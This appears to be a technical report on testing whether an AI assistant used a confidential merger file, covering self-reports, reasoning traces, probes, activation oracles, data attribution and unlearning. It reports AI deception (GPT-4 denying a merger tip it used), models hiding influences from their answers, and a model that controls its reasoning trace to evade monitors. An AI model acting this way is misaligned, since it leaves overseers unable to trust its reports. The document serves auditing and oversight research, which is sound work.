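These tests show that Step-3.5-Flash relied on what it had learned about the companies. They do not show that it remembered future prices, and its losses suggest that it traded mostly on the companies' reputations. Masking removes legitimate background knowledge along with any improper memory, so it can either improve or worsen a model's performance. In a study of masked headlines described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a model's general knowledge of the companies distracted it more than knowledge of later events helped it.

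The Juniper bank could use masking without training another model. It would give the manager's research pack to both the fine-tuned model and the original one, with the target's real name in some runs and an invented name in others. Suppose they recommend the target at these rates:

| Model | Real name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 50% | 24% |
| Original | 22% | 20% |

Fine-tuning raised the rate by 28 points with the real name but only 4 points with the invented one. The 4 points may reflect a general preference, such as for the industries in the bank's deal files. The other 24 points depend on the target's name. With 100 runs in each cell, the margin of error on those 24 points would be about 17 points, so the bank should do more runs. It would also have to check whether other documents in the fine-tuning data mentioned the target, because the model could have learned to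 favor the name from them.

Other methods leave the names in place and try to suppress the memory. FinCAD, also covered in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, subtracts what a prompt makes the model recall, which reduced inflated returns in backtests by up to 67.1 percent. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) tested how changing a model's internal activity affected its forecasts about mergers and drugs. Strengthening features linked to awareness of time substantially reduced lookahead bias, but suppressing the features that seemed to represent the bias did not have the same effect. An engineer who suppresses a feature that seems to represent the Juniper secret therefore cannot assume the secret no longer influences the model.

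### Models trained only on text up to a date

A more reliable way to keep a model from using later information is to exclude that information from its training. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such date-limited models. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and the much larger TypewriterLM was trained only on English text written before 1913. DatedGPT consists of twelve models with the same design and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so a researcher can give a 2018 headline to the 2017 and 2024 versions and compare their forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues report that DatedGPT's developers found a return-prediction premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation for models whose training covered the outcomes.

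Most of these models are too small for their results to establish how larger ones behave. Qian and colleagues tested 11 versions from three families and found that they knew almost none of the financial facts, whether the facts came from before or after the models' cutoffs. Tests on models that retained so little cannot show what happens when a model uses retained information. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes comparisons between ChronoGPT and unrestricted models of similar size as a conservative lower bound on lookahead bias.

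Larger date-limited models are becoming practical. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) trained models with 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of dated text, and the models came close to matching strong open models trained without a date limit. It also suggests that later text might not improve forecasts of returns because models learn to predict words, and what they absorb from later articles may not be in a form that helps them predict prices.

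The bank can apply the same idea to one file by giving the manager's request to models fine-tuned with and without the Juniper documents. Training is partly random, so two models trained on identical data can still behave differently, and the bank needs several of each kind. Suppose it trains five models with the file and five without it, and all five with the file recommend the target more often than any of the others. If the file made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five models out of ten. The bank would also have to leave out every other document that reveals the deal, including emails and earlier drafts, or the comparison models could learn the secret too.

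## What the model's own account and its internal states can show

Asking the assistant whether it relied on the merger file takes far less compute than training ten models to examine one trade. But in Apollo Research's trading experiment, GPT-4 usually denied knowing about the merger tip, so an investigator needs to know how often such answers are true.

The timing of the investigator's question also matters. In a new conversation, the assistant can only guess unless the software supplies a record of the earlier one. In the same conversation, it can reread the file and its own recommendation, but anyone who has the log can do the same.

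### How accurately models report their reliance

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave eleven leading models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each question came with a user's tentative suggestion, which was correct in one version and wrong in another. The models had to end with a line naming any supplied information that their answer depended on, or "none". Zhou and colleagues labeled each suggestion influential or non-influential by rerunning the question four times without it, and scored the models by:

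balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions named + share of non-influential suggestions not named)

A model that always writes "none" or always names every suggestion scores 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 percent of cases and rarely disclosed the influence elsewhere in the response.

The table shows how informative a statement from each of four of these models would be, assuming a 50% chance beforehand that the suggestion had influenced the answer.

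| Model | Names an influential suggestion | Names a non-influential suggestion | Chance of influence if the model names it | Chance of influence if the model writes "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 52% | 45% |

A "none" from Claude Opus 5.5 lowers the chance of influence only from 50 to 48 percent, because the model writes "none" almost every time. An admission raises the chance to about 83 percent, but this estimate is rough because the model named only about a dozen influential suggestions. An admission from GPT-5 mini is almost no evidence of influence.

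### Training models to report their reliance

Zhou and colleagues also developed a training method called CREDIT. A model answers a question and writes its "relied on" line. Rerunning the model without the supplied information shows whether the answer depended on that information. Software then corrects the line without changing the reasoning or the answer, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The labels come from the reruns, so nobody has to write them by hand.

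On a small set of trivia questions, this raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On the larger set of 1,708 questions, the trained models scored about 0.8. If the chance of influence again started at 50 percent, an admission from the trained Qwen3-8B would raise it to 87 percent, and an answer of "none" would lower it to 26 percent.

The trained models still make mistakes when reporting what they relied on. Asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, Qwen3-8B answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four runs where no answer was suggested. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and wrote that it had relied on nothing. The opposite error, reporting reliance on information that did not affect the answer, occurs mostly when the model could already answer correctly and the supplied information agreed with its answer.

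Accuracy also depends on where the information appears. The closest test to version A of Project Juniper used passages that argued for wrong answers to science questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B named 98 percent of the passages that had influenced it, but also 65 percent of those that had not. Training cut the second figure to between 21 and 38 percent. Training barely helped with notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. When such a note simply stated a wrong answer, the trained model almost always followed it, but named the note in only 2 percent of the cases where the note had influenced its answer. Even after training, the assistant could therefore fail to report a Juniper detail in its system prompt.

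Zhou and colleagues warn against reading "none" as proof that a model answered from its own knowledge. Because the training labels measure dependence rather than reliance, even a perfectly trained model would write "none" if the merger file only added support for a purchase the assistant would have made anyway.

Rerunning the model is still the better test. A single extra answer without the suggestion matched the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to set the label.

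### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, may reveal an influence that the answer omits. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the model wrote in its trace that the answer came from a tag in the question's metadata, but its final line read "none".

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often traces mention such influences. They added six types of hints to multiple-choice questions and checked the traces when a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Traces that left out the influence were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long and detailed explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

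Both models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open models, using 498 questions and the same types of hints. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Scoring may explain part of any difference from the 2025 figures, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

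A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence but suppress the acknowledgment in their answers. Some of the gap may simply reflect that answers are shorter, and a keyword may show only that the model mentioned the hint. Either way, a bank that saves only the answers loses useful evidence. It may be unable to save the reasoning, however, since the commercial services that Zhou and colleagues tested did not show it.

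Newer models may also disclose less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, controls the content of its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. The findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it usually does. Even without such instructions, a model can use remembered outcomes without revealing this in its trace, as the forecasting experiments showed.

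### Whether models have special access to their reasons

Karvonen and colleagues found that language models predicted their own behavior no better than another model could after the same training. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on data about themselves and about each other, to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. If a model had private information about its own workings, it should have had an advantage in predicting its own behavior. The result gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that a model explaining its decision is reporting something it observed.

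Training made the predictions much better, but only about as good as those Claude Opus 4.8 made from reading the transcript. On this evidence, the Juniper assistant's explanation deserves about as much weight as the opinion of another capable model that has read the same log. The models were small, and Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, so larger models might still have some special access.

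### Probes and the difference between representation and use

Instead of asking the model, an engineer can examine its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. Unlike the weights, these change with every prompt. Probes usually read them with a simple formula. The engineer records the activations *h* for prompts where some information is present and for others where it is absent, then finds the coefficients *w* and *b* that best separate the two groups:

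Pr(information present) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its own coefficient and adding the results.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf". Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the user had asked about something unrelated. Bersia and Gaintseva interpret this as a lasting trace of the word, because answering an unrelated question doesn't require it. The probes may also have learned to recognize the individual models, since examples from the same models appeared in both the training and test data.

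Suppose a probe detects the target's identity in version C while the assistant is choosing shares. It might detect the same thing while the assistant is recommending a restaurant. To show that the representation drives the recommendation, the engineer has to change it and see what happens. If *u* is the direction in the activations that represents the target's identity, scaled to length 1, the engineer can remove it at each step:

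*h*(new) = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*

If the assistant recommends the target in 50 percent of runs before the engineer removes the representation and 24 percent afterward, and removing a random direction makes no difference, then the representation was helping to cause the recommendation. If the rate stays at 50 percent, the representation may not have affected the recommendation, or the model may also hold the information in a form that the edit missed. The engineer should therefore check whether the edited model can still state the facts of the deal.

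### Activation oracles

A probe detects only what its engineer trained it to detect. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* introduces a more flexible tool, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. An engineer typically builds an oracle by adding an adapter to a copy of the model under study. An investigator could give the oracle the Juniper assistant's activations and ask which company they concern.

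*Activation Oracles* reports that its tool beat every other method on two of three tests of uncovering a model's secrets. That success is relative. According to MINT Research's *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model*, oracles recovered 21 percent of hidden words in one of these tests, compared with 4 percent for the best competing method for reading a model's internals.

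An oracle's answer may also have little to do with the decision. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* warns that oracles can paraphrase the text near an activation or answer from their own weights. One of its tests closely resembles the Juniper question. In some cases, a user's preference had changed a model's answer, but the model's reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracles could not reliably distinguish these cases from those in which the user had not influenced the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* adds that oracles sometimes give answers that are false or too vague to check.

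Karvonen and colleagues found a similar weakness in three tools that read activations, including oracles. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior, and let it query one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described both the edited item and the behavior, but almost never connected them. In the cases where the edit did change the behavior, one tool's output included an explicit statement that the item caused the behavior only 0.6 percent of the time.

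### Oracles that miss what their base model shares

An oracle can also be unable to detect what an investigator is looking for. In *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (August 2026), Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues studied small models that other training had given either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. They built one oracle from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model and one from an ordinary model, then used all three to examine both groups.

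Each oracle tended to miss the quirk in its own base model. MINT Research estimates from the published charts that, on the Italian-food models, the ordinary oracle scored about 0.65, the submarine oracle 0.57 and the Italian-food oracle 0.19. On the submarine models, the ordinary and Italian-food oracles each scored about 0.7 and the submarine oracle 0.03.

These figures overstate the blind spot. The oracles received the examined model's activations minus those of their own base model, and this subtraction may have removed much of a shared quirk. With unsubtracted activations, the scores on the Italian-food models were about 0.23, 0.21 and 0.12 in the same order. Every oracle did poorly, though the matching one still did worst.

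Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to report what varies between prompts and ignore what stays constant, such as a fixed preference, because its training questions are about each prompt's topic. They offer this as an intuition, and their experiment covers a worst case in which the base model fully expresses the quirk.

Bersia and Gaintseva found the same problem with secret words. In one group of models, an oracle built from the original model named the word 94 percent of the time. Oracles built from a model with a different secret named it 71 percent of the time, and those built from a model with the same secret 35 percent. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracles. In a post also titled *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, they report that removing the changes that training had made to an oracle's middle layers partly restored its ability to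 name the word. This kind of intervention shows a cause, whereas the probes had shown only that the word was represented. The failing oracles were usually confident, so their confidence could not be used to detect the failures.

For version C, the bank should therefore build its oracle from the original model, which never trained on the Juniper file. If a secret was in the pretraining data, there may be no earlier version that never trained on it.

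### Findings of use and non-use

An account is most useful as evidence of use when it contains something an investigator can check. If the Juniper assistant's trace includes the exact offer price, which appeared only in the merger file, the assistant had that information when it made the recommendation, which is strong evidence of awareness. The trace is also good evidence of use if the price appears there as the basis for the recommendation, and the bank can confirm use by rerunning the request without the file. A statement that the assistant relied on the file is weaker evidence if it includes no such detail, because some models name sources that made no difference to their answers. Detecting the deal with a probe or an oracle supports possession or awareness, but only an intervention can show that the detected information affected the recommendation.

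Denials, reasoning traces that don't mention the information, and oracles that detect nothing are much weaker evidence that the model didn't use it. Their value depends on how often the same method reveals an influence when there is one. Claude Opus 5.5's statements revealed the influence of user suggestions 10 percent of the time. A low omission rate would make a denial more credible, but only for the kind of information on which someone had measured that rate.

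Showing that the assistant didn't use the file is harder than showing that it did, because it requires ruling out every route from the file to the recommendation rather than finding one. A bank that has to rebut a presumption of use should therefore rely on its logs and comparison tests, not on the assistant's denials.

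## Tracing an output back to training documents

The bank can compare models trained with and without the Juniper file because it already suspects that file. But often nobody knows which document to suspect. The bank fine-tuned its model on hundreds of deal documents, and any of them might have led the assistant to recommend the target. Data attribution starts from the output and estimates how much each training document contributed to it. Scoring the parts of a prompt has the same aim, but testing the effect of removing a training document requires training the model again.

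### Leave-one-out retraining

The ideal test is to train a second model on everything except one document and compare the two:

effect of removal = behavior without the document − behavior with it

Leave-one-out retraining measures a document's influence by training the model again without that document and comparing a behavior, such as the probability that the assistant names the target. If the bank had 500 documents, it would need several extra models for each of them. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes calculating this influence exactly as infeasible for large models.

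### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a document without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. They calculate what would happen if a document counted very slightly more in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the formula in this form:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

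- θ is the model's trained weights, and *z* is the document.
- ∇*f*(θ) is how fast the behavior *f* would change if each weight rose slightly.
- ∇*L*(*z*, θ) is how fast the model's error on the document would change if each weight rose slightly. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error on all the training data curves around the current weights. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resists each change.

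A positive influence score means that giving the document more weight would strengthen the behavior. Removing one document out of *n* lowers its weight by 1/*n*, so the estimated effect of removing it is its influence score divided by −*n*.

For example, a very simple "model" might have a single weight, θ, and always output that number. If its error on a training number *z* is ½(θ − *z*)², training on 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 sets θ to their mean, 10. Retraining without 30 sets θ to 5, a change of −5.

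For the influence estimate, the error on 30 changes at a rate of 10 − 30 = −20. The curvature is 1 and the output changes one for one with the weight, so the influence is 20 and the estimated effect of removal is −20/5 = −4. The estimate is too small because it extends a straight line from a tiny change, and removing a fifth of the data is a large change. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be only 0.1 percent too small.

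Language models pose other problems that more data does not solve. The formula assumes that training continued until the error could fall no further, but developers usually stop training before then. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that the usual corrections make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing a document. They add that even exact leave-one-out results vary with the randomness of training and can miss the effects of groups of documents.

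### Secrets that appear in several documents

Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 30. The mean is 14.4. Removing one copy of 30 moves it to 10.5, a change of −3.9. Removing both moves it to 4, a change of −10.4, more than twice as much. The influence estimate is −3.12 for each copy, so the two estimates add up to only −6.24.

The difference would be far greater if the "model" output the largest number instead of the mean. Removing one 30 would then change nothing, but removing both would lower the output from 30 to 6. A language model that can learn the offer price from any one of three memos would behave more like the maximum than the mean, so the bank has to test the memos as a group, as it would with interchangeable memos in a prompt.

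### What the methods need from the developer

| Family | How it scores a document | What the developer must supply | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Estimates the effect of changing the document's weight, using the finished model | The weights and the training documents | Retraining without the highest-ranked documents |
| Trajectory-based | Follows the document's effect through the later steps of training | Saved versions of the model and a record of the training run | Retraining with the document left out of one step |
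| Retraining on random subsets | Compares models that did and did not train on the document | The documents, the training software and enough computing power for many runs | Predicting the behavior of models trained on new subsets |
| Text matching | Looks for words or phrases that the document shares with the output | The training documents | Finding documents already known to state a fact |

All four need the training documents, so an outsider usually depends on the developer or a court order. OLMoTrace finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It works for the OLMo models because their training data is public. A match shows that the model had access to the wording, but not that the output depended on it. The Juniper assistant's remark about solid earnings could match dozens of reports that contain nothing confidential.

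**Gradient-based methods** include influence functions, and their main difficulty is the size of the Hessian. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) calculate that storing the Hessian for one layer of the small model GPT-2 would take more than 80 gigabytes, even after compressing that layer's data sixteenfold. They compress the data further to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights. The Juniper bank has far fewer documents, so the computation and storage required would not prevent it from using such a method.

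Berdoz and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from the output. They train the model briefly on it, once to make the output more likely and once to make it less likely, then look for the training documents on which the model's predictions change most. When they removed the highest-ranked passages and retrained small models from scratch, the output became harder to predict than when they removed passages chosen by three competing methods. They tested this on only four outputs.

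**Trajectory-based methods** need the most detailed records, including the order of the documents and the settings of the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods assume a simpler optimizer than the one most developers use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation with the results of actual retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 in one test on GPT-2. For Llama 3.2 1B, a more recent model, the corrected correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.67, depending on the size of the training steps. Accuracy was lower for documents the model saw early, because small errors accumulate over the remaining steps.

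Deng and colleagues' check leaves a document out of one training step. If fine-tuning went through the Juniper file three times, the check would test only one of the three exposures.

**Retraining on random subsets** takes a lot of compute, but it handles repeated secrets better than leave-one-out retraining does. Suppose the secret appears in two memos, and the bank fine-tunes 100 models, each on a random half of its documents. About 25 of the models will have seen neither memo, and the bank can compare them with the rest.

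Researchers use the same design to check methods that need less computation. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a test with 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained on half of the data. For each version, the method adds up the scores of the documents in that half to predict the version's error on a new text. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual errors is called the linear datamodeling score. A high correlation is good evidence that a method works on average, but the method could still be wrong about one file. The test also assumes that the documents' effects add up, which is false when either of two memos would be enough to produce the output.

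### Choosing which behavior to explain

Two methods can rank documents differently without either being wrong, because they may estimate the effects of different changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separate three choices: which behavior to measure, what to change about the training document, and how the model responds to the change. They tested these choices on an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate the effects exactly. Changing any one of the choices could change how the training examples ranked. For instance, removing an example produced a different ranking from giving it more weight.

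The choice of behavior matters most for the Juniper case. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, including planted examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. They then used TracIn, a trajectory-based method, to look for the planted examples. When they measured the model's score for the answer, 94.7 percent of the highest-ranked 5 percent of examples were planted. The share was 56.8 percent when they measured the model's average error over the whole response, and 12.1 percent, about the same as for a random choice, when they measured only the explanation.

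Retraining confirmed the best result. Without the highest-ranked 10 percent of examples, the retrained model gave the planted answer about 5 percent of the time, down from 80.9 percent.

Most of the Juniper assistant's answer consists of public reasons for buying the shares. If the bank measured the whole answer, the method would probably identify documents about earnings and share prices. The bank should instead measure the probability of the target's name.

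### Finding the source of a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the text from which a model learned a fact. They trained small models from scratch on Wikipedia, with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as those naming both Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the model trained on the full text had learned, at most 26 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences per fact mentioned both names. With one common method, 66 percent mentioned just one.

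Some of those sentences may have helped. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the model's accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, so it had apparently learned many of the facts from less direct evidence. The models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each one only once. Even so, their results suggest that any document that mentions Juniper's target could receive a high influence score, even if it doesn't mention the deal.

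Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the problem of indirect evidence by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on facts about made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same value. They therefore knew which documents had taught the model each fact. They varied the number of documents per fact and measured what share of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

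The gradient-based method TRAK found about 90 percent of the sources when there was one document per fact, but less than 10 percent when there were 50. The share found by EK-FAC, another gradient-based method, fell from 70 to 45 percent. TRAK found almost none of the sources when Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions.

They trace part of the failure to how the methods measure error. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then:

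gradient of the usual error = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds error

The log-odds error is −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. If the model has learned the offer price so well that *p* is 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1 percent as large as the log-odds gradient. The memo it learned the price from can therefore look unimportant. The usual methods also average over a whole document, so one line with the price has little effect on the score of a 40-page file.

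Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds error and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The log-odds change also helped on a separate set of real facts. When they deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest with this change and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent when they used the original TRAK.

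Simple word matching did well on the invented facts because each function had a unique name. It would be less useful for Juniper, since the assistant's answer contained neither the code name nor the price.

### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

If a method has found the documents responsible for a behavior, deleting them and retraining should weaken the behavior more than deleting random documents. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this on seven behaviors that OLMo 3 7B showed after fine-tuning, such as using bold type and refusing harmful requests. They ranked about 25,000 training examples with several methods, deleted the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained. For most behaviors, deleting the top-ranked examples worked no better than random deletion, and refusal was the only clear exception. After the 10 percent deletions, the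 model still produced text telling users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained such wording.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, because many appeared even when they fine-tuned it only on coding problems. The Juniper bank could also wrongly trace a recommendation to its fine-tuning data if it searched only that data and the original model would have made the same recommendation.

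They also ran a test in which they knew the source. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. They then deleted the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

| Method of choosing examples | Share of the risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
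|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

The language model probably did best because risky advice is easy to recognize when you read it. Someone who knows about the deal can also easily recognize a merger file, so reading or searching the documents may be a better first step for the bank than calculating influence.

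Luo and colleagues studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. For four models, they deleted or double-weighted the 2.5 percent of training examples that influence functions ranked highest or lowest. The effects were weak and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had much larger effects than deleting or double-weighting them, and larger effects than rewriting random examples.

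They found the same pattern for refusing harmful requests. One model scored 84.1 percent on HarmBench, a safety test. Deleting the examples that supposedly did most to encourage refusal lowered the score to 82.5 percent, while deleting random examples lowered it further, to 80.6 percent. Rewriting the supposedly influential examples to show compliance lowered it to 41.6 percent, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 63.1 percent.

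Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find useful places to intervene, and the rewriting results support this. But a rewritten example teaches the model something new, so its effect does not show that the original example caused the original behavior. If the bank rewrote a Juniper memo to recommend selling and the assistant then stopped recommending the target, this would not show that the original memo had caused the earlier recommendation to buy. Testing that would require deleting the memo and retraining the model.

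### Choosing a method to suit a claim

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into families based on gradients, the models' internal states, separate text-comparison models or shared words. Rankings from different families agreed poorly, and the correlation between gradient-based methods and text-comparison models was negligible. The paper also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family.

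They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a desired claim and ignore negative results from others. This is a serious risk in litigation. Suppose each method has a 5 percent chance of ranking an irrelevant file among the top 5 percent of documents. If an accuser tries four independent methods, the chance that at least one ranks the file that high is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. With 12 independent methods it would be 46 percent, though methods from the same family are not fully independent.

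The bank could exploit the same disagreement by presenting only the result of a method that missed an influential file. If four independent methods each detect such a file 80 percent of the time, at least one will miss it 59 percent of the time.

Even with a single test, small choices can change which method looks best. Berdoz and colleagues trained a model for one more step on the highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of an output changed. On Wikipedia text, simple word matching did better than their own method when they trained on only the top passage, but worse when they trained on the top three.

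The parties can limit this freedom by agreeing on a protocol before anyone calculates a score. For Juniper, it would need to fix:

- The behavior to measure, such as the probability that the assistant names the target in response to the manager's exact request.
- The documents to test as a group, including drafts, emails and summaries that state the same facts.
- The attribution method, its version and its settings, with a duty to disclose the results of any other method that either party has tried.
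- The retraining that will confirm or overrule the scores, including the starting model, the number of runs and a control that removes equally many random documents.
- The size of effect that will count as influence.

Retraining should take priority wherever it is affordable, as it is for the bank's own fine-tuning. For a secret in the pretraining data, the parties may have to rely on weaker evidence, either attribution scores or a model from which engineers have tried to remove the secret.

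The protocol should also test the method itself. An independent expert could invent 20 deals, write several memos about each, and fine-tune a copy of the model on the memos and the bank's documents. The expert would then check how often the method finds the right memos and how often it ranks unrelated ones above them. If the method finds the memos for only six of the 20 deals, a low score for the Juniper file is weak evidence that the file had no influence.

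## Removing information from a trained model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The bank's client might demand it as a remedy, so that the assistant can no longer reveal or exploit the deal. An investigator might use it to produce the comparison model needed for a test of use. Repeating the bank's fine-tuning without the file would serve both purposes. For a secret in the pretraining data, unlearning may be the only affordable substitute for retraining.

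### Exact and bounded unlearning

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines exact unlearning by comparing probabilities, because training is partly random. Unlearning a document is exact if the procedure is as likely to produce any given model as training without the document from the start. The paper points out that models trained on the same data can have different weights, and that matching weights do not prove that the training data matched. An auditor therefore cannot confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the weights, and has to check how the developer produced them.

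A weaker definition allows a limited difference. For every set *S* of possible models:

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(unlearned model is in *S*) / Pr(retrained model is in *S*) ≤ e^ε

In words, any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely, and at least 1/e^ε times as likely, after unlearning as after retraining. In exact unlearning, ε is zero. The limit also applies to the models' behavior. If retrained models would recommend Juniper's target in 20 percent of runs and ε is 0.1, unlearned models would recommend it in 18 to 22 percent. If ε is 1, the range is 7 to 54 percent, which is too wide to be useful.

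Bourtoule and colleagues reject bounded guarantees because some influence may remain. Their standard is probably stricter than a court would need, since a small, known bound ε on that influence would be good evidence. But such a bound is hard to obtain. They describe a method that corrects the weights in one step and adds noise to hide what is left, but it works mainly for simple models. The usual methods for large language models provide no such bound.

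Both definitions concern documents. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) instead defines the removal of a fact. If the fact had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. For Juniper, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the offer was $41 or $43 a share. This is closer to what the client wants, because the same price may appear in several documents.

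### SISA training

Bourtoule and colleagues also developed SISA, a way of organizing training so that exact unlearning costs less. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. It divides each shard into slices and trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving the weights before adding each slice.
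4. To answer a question, the software combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
5. To remove a document, the developer returns to the weights saved before that document's slice, deletes the document and repeats the training from there.

Suppose the bank divides 500 deal documents into ten shards of 50, and each shard into five slices of ten. If each stage goes through its data equally often, the five stages cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, or 15 in total. If the Juniper file is in the fourth slice, the bank repeats the last two stages, which cost 9 units. That is 60 percent of the work for one shard and 6 percent of the work for all ten. With *S* shards and *R* slices, the greatest possible saving is:

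full retraining cost / SISA cost = (*R* + 1)*S* / 2

This is 30 for the bank if the file is in the last slice. If three shards contain drafts of the file, the bank has to retrain all three models, so it should keep each deal's documents in one shard.

SISA's time savings over full retraining shrink as deletion requests accumulate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight requests on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On the large image collection ImageNet, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about 2 points. In *IDSISA* (2026), fully retraining a small image classifier took 8 to 10 hours per request, while SISA took about 2.4 hours for one request and 15.4 hours for ten.

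Splitting the training data into more shards makes each removal faster but leaves each model with less data to learn from. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 shards to 200 cut the retraining time for a text classifier from 0.19 to 0.0035 seconds and lowered its accuracy from 80.7 to 78.6 percent.

A large language model needs far more data and storage. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, a developer would have to save 1,000 sets of weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, that is 140 terabytes. All 20 models would also have to process every question. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that SISA is rarely practical for modern language models because of the storage and specialized training it requires. SISA also has to be in place before training, so it cannot help with a model that was trained without it.

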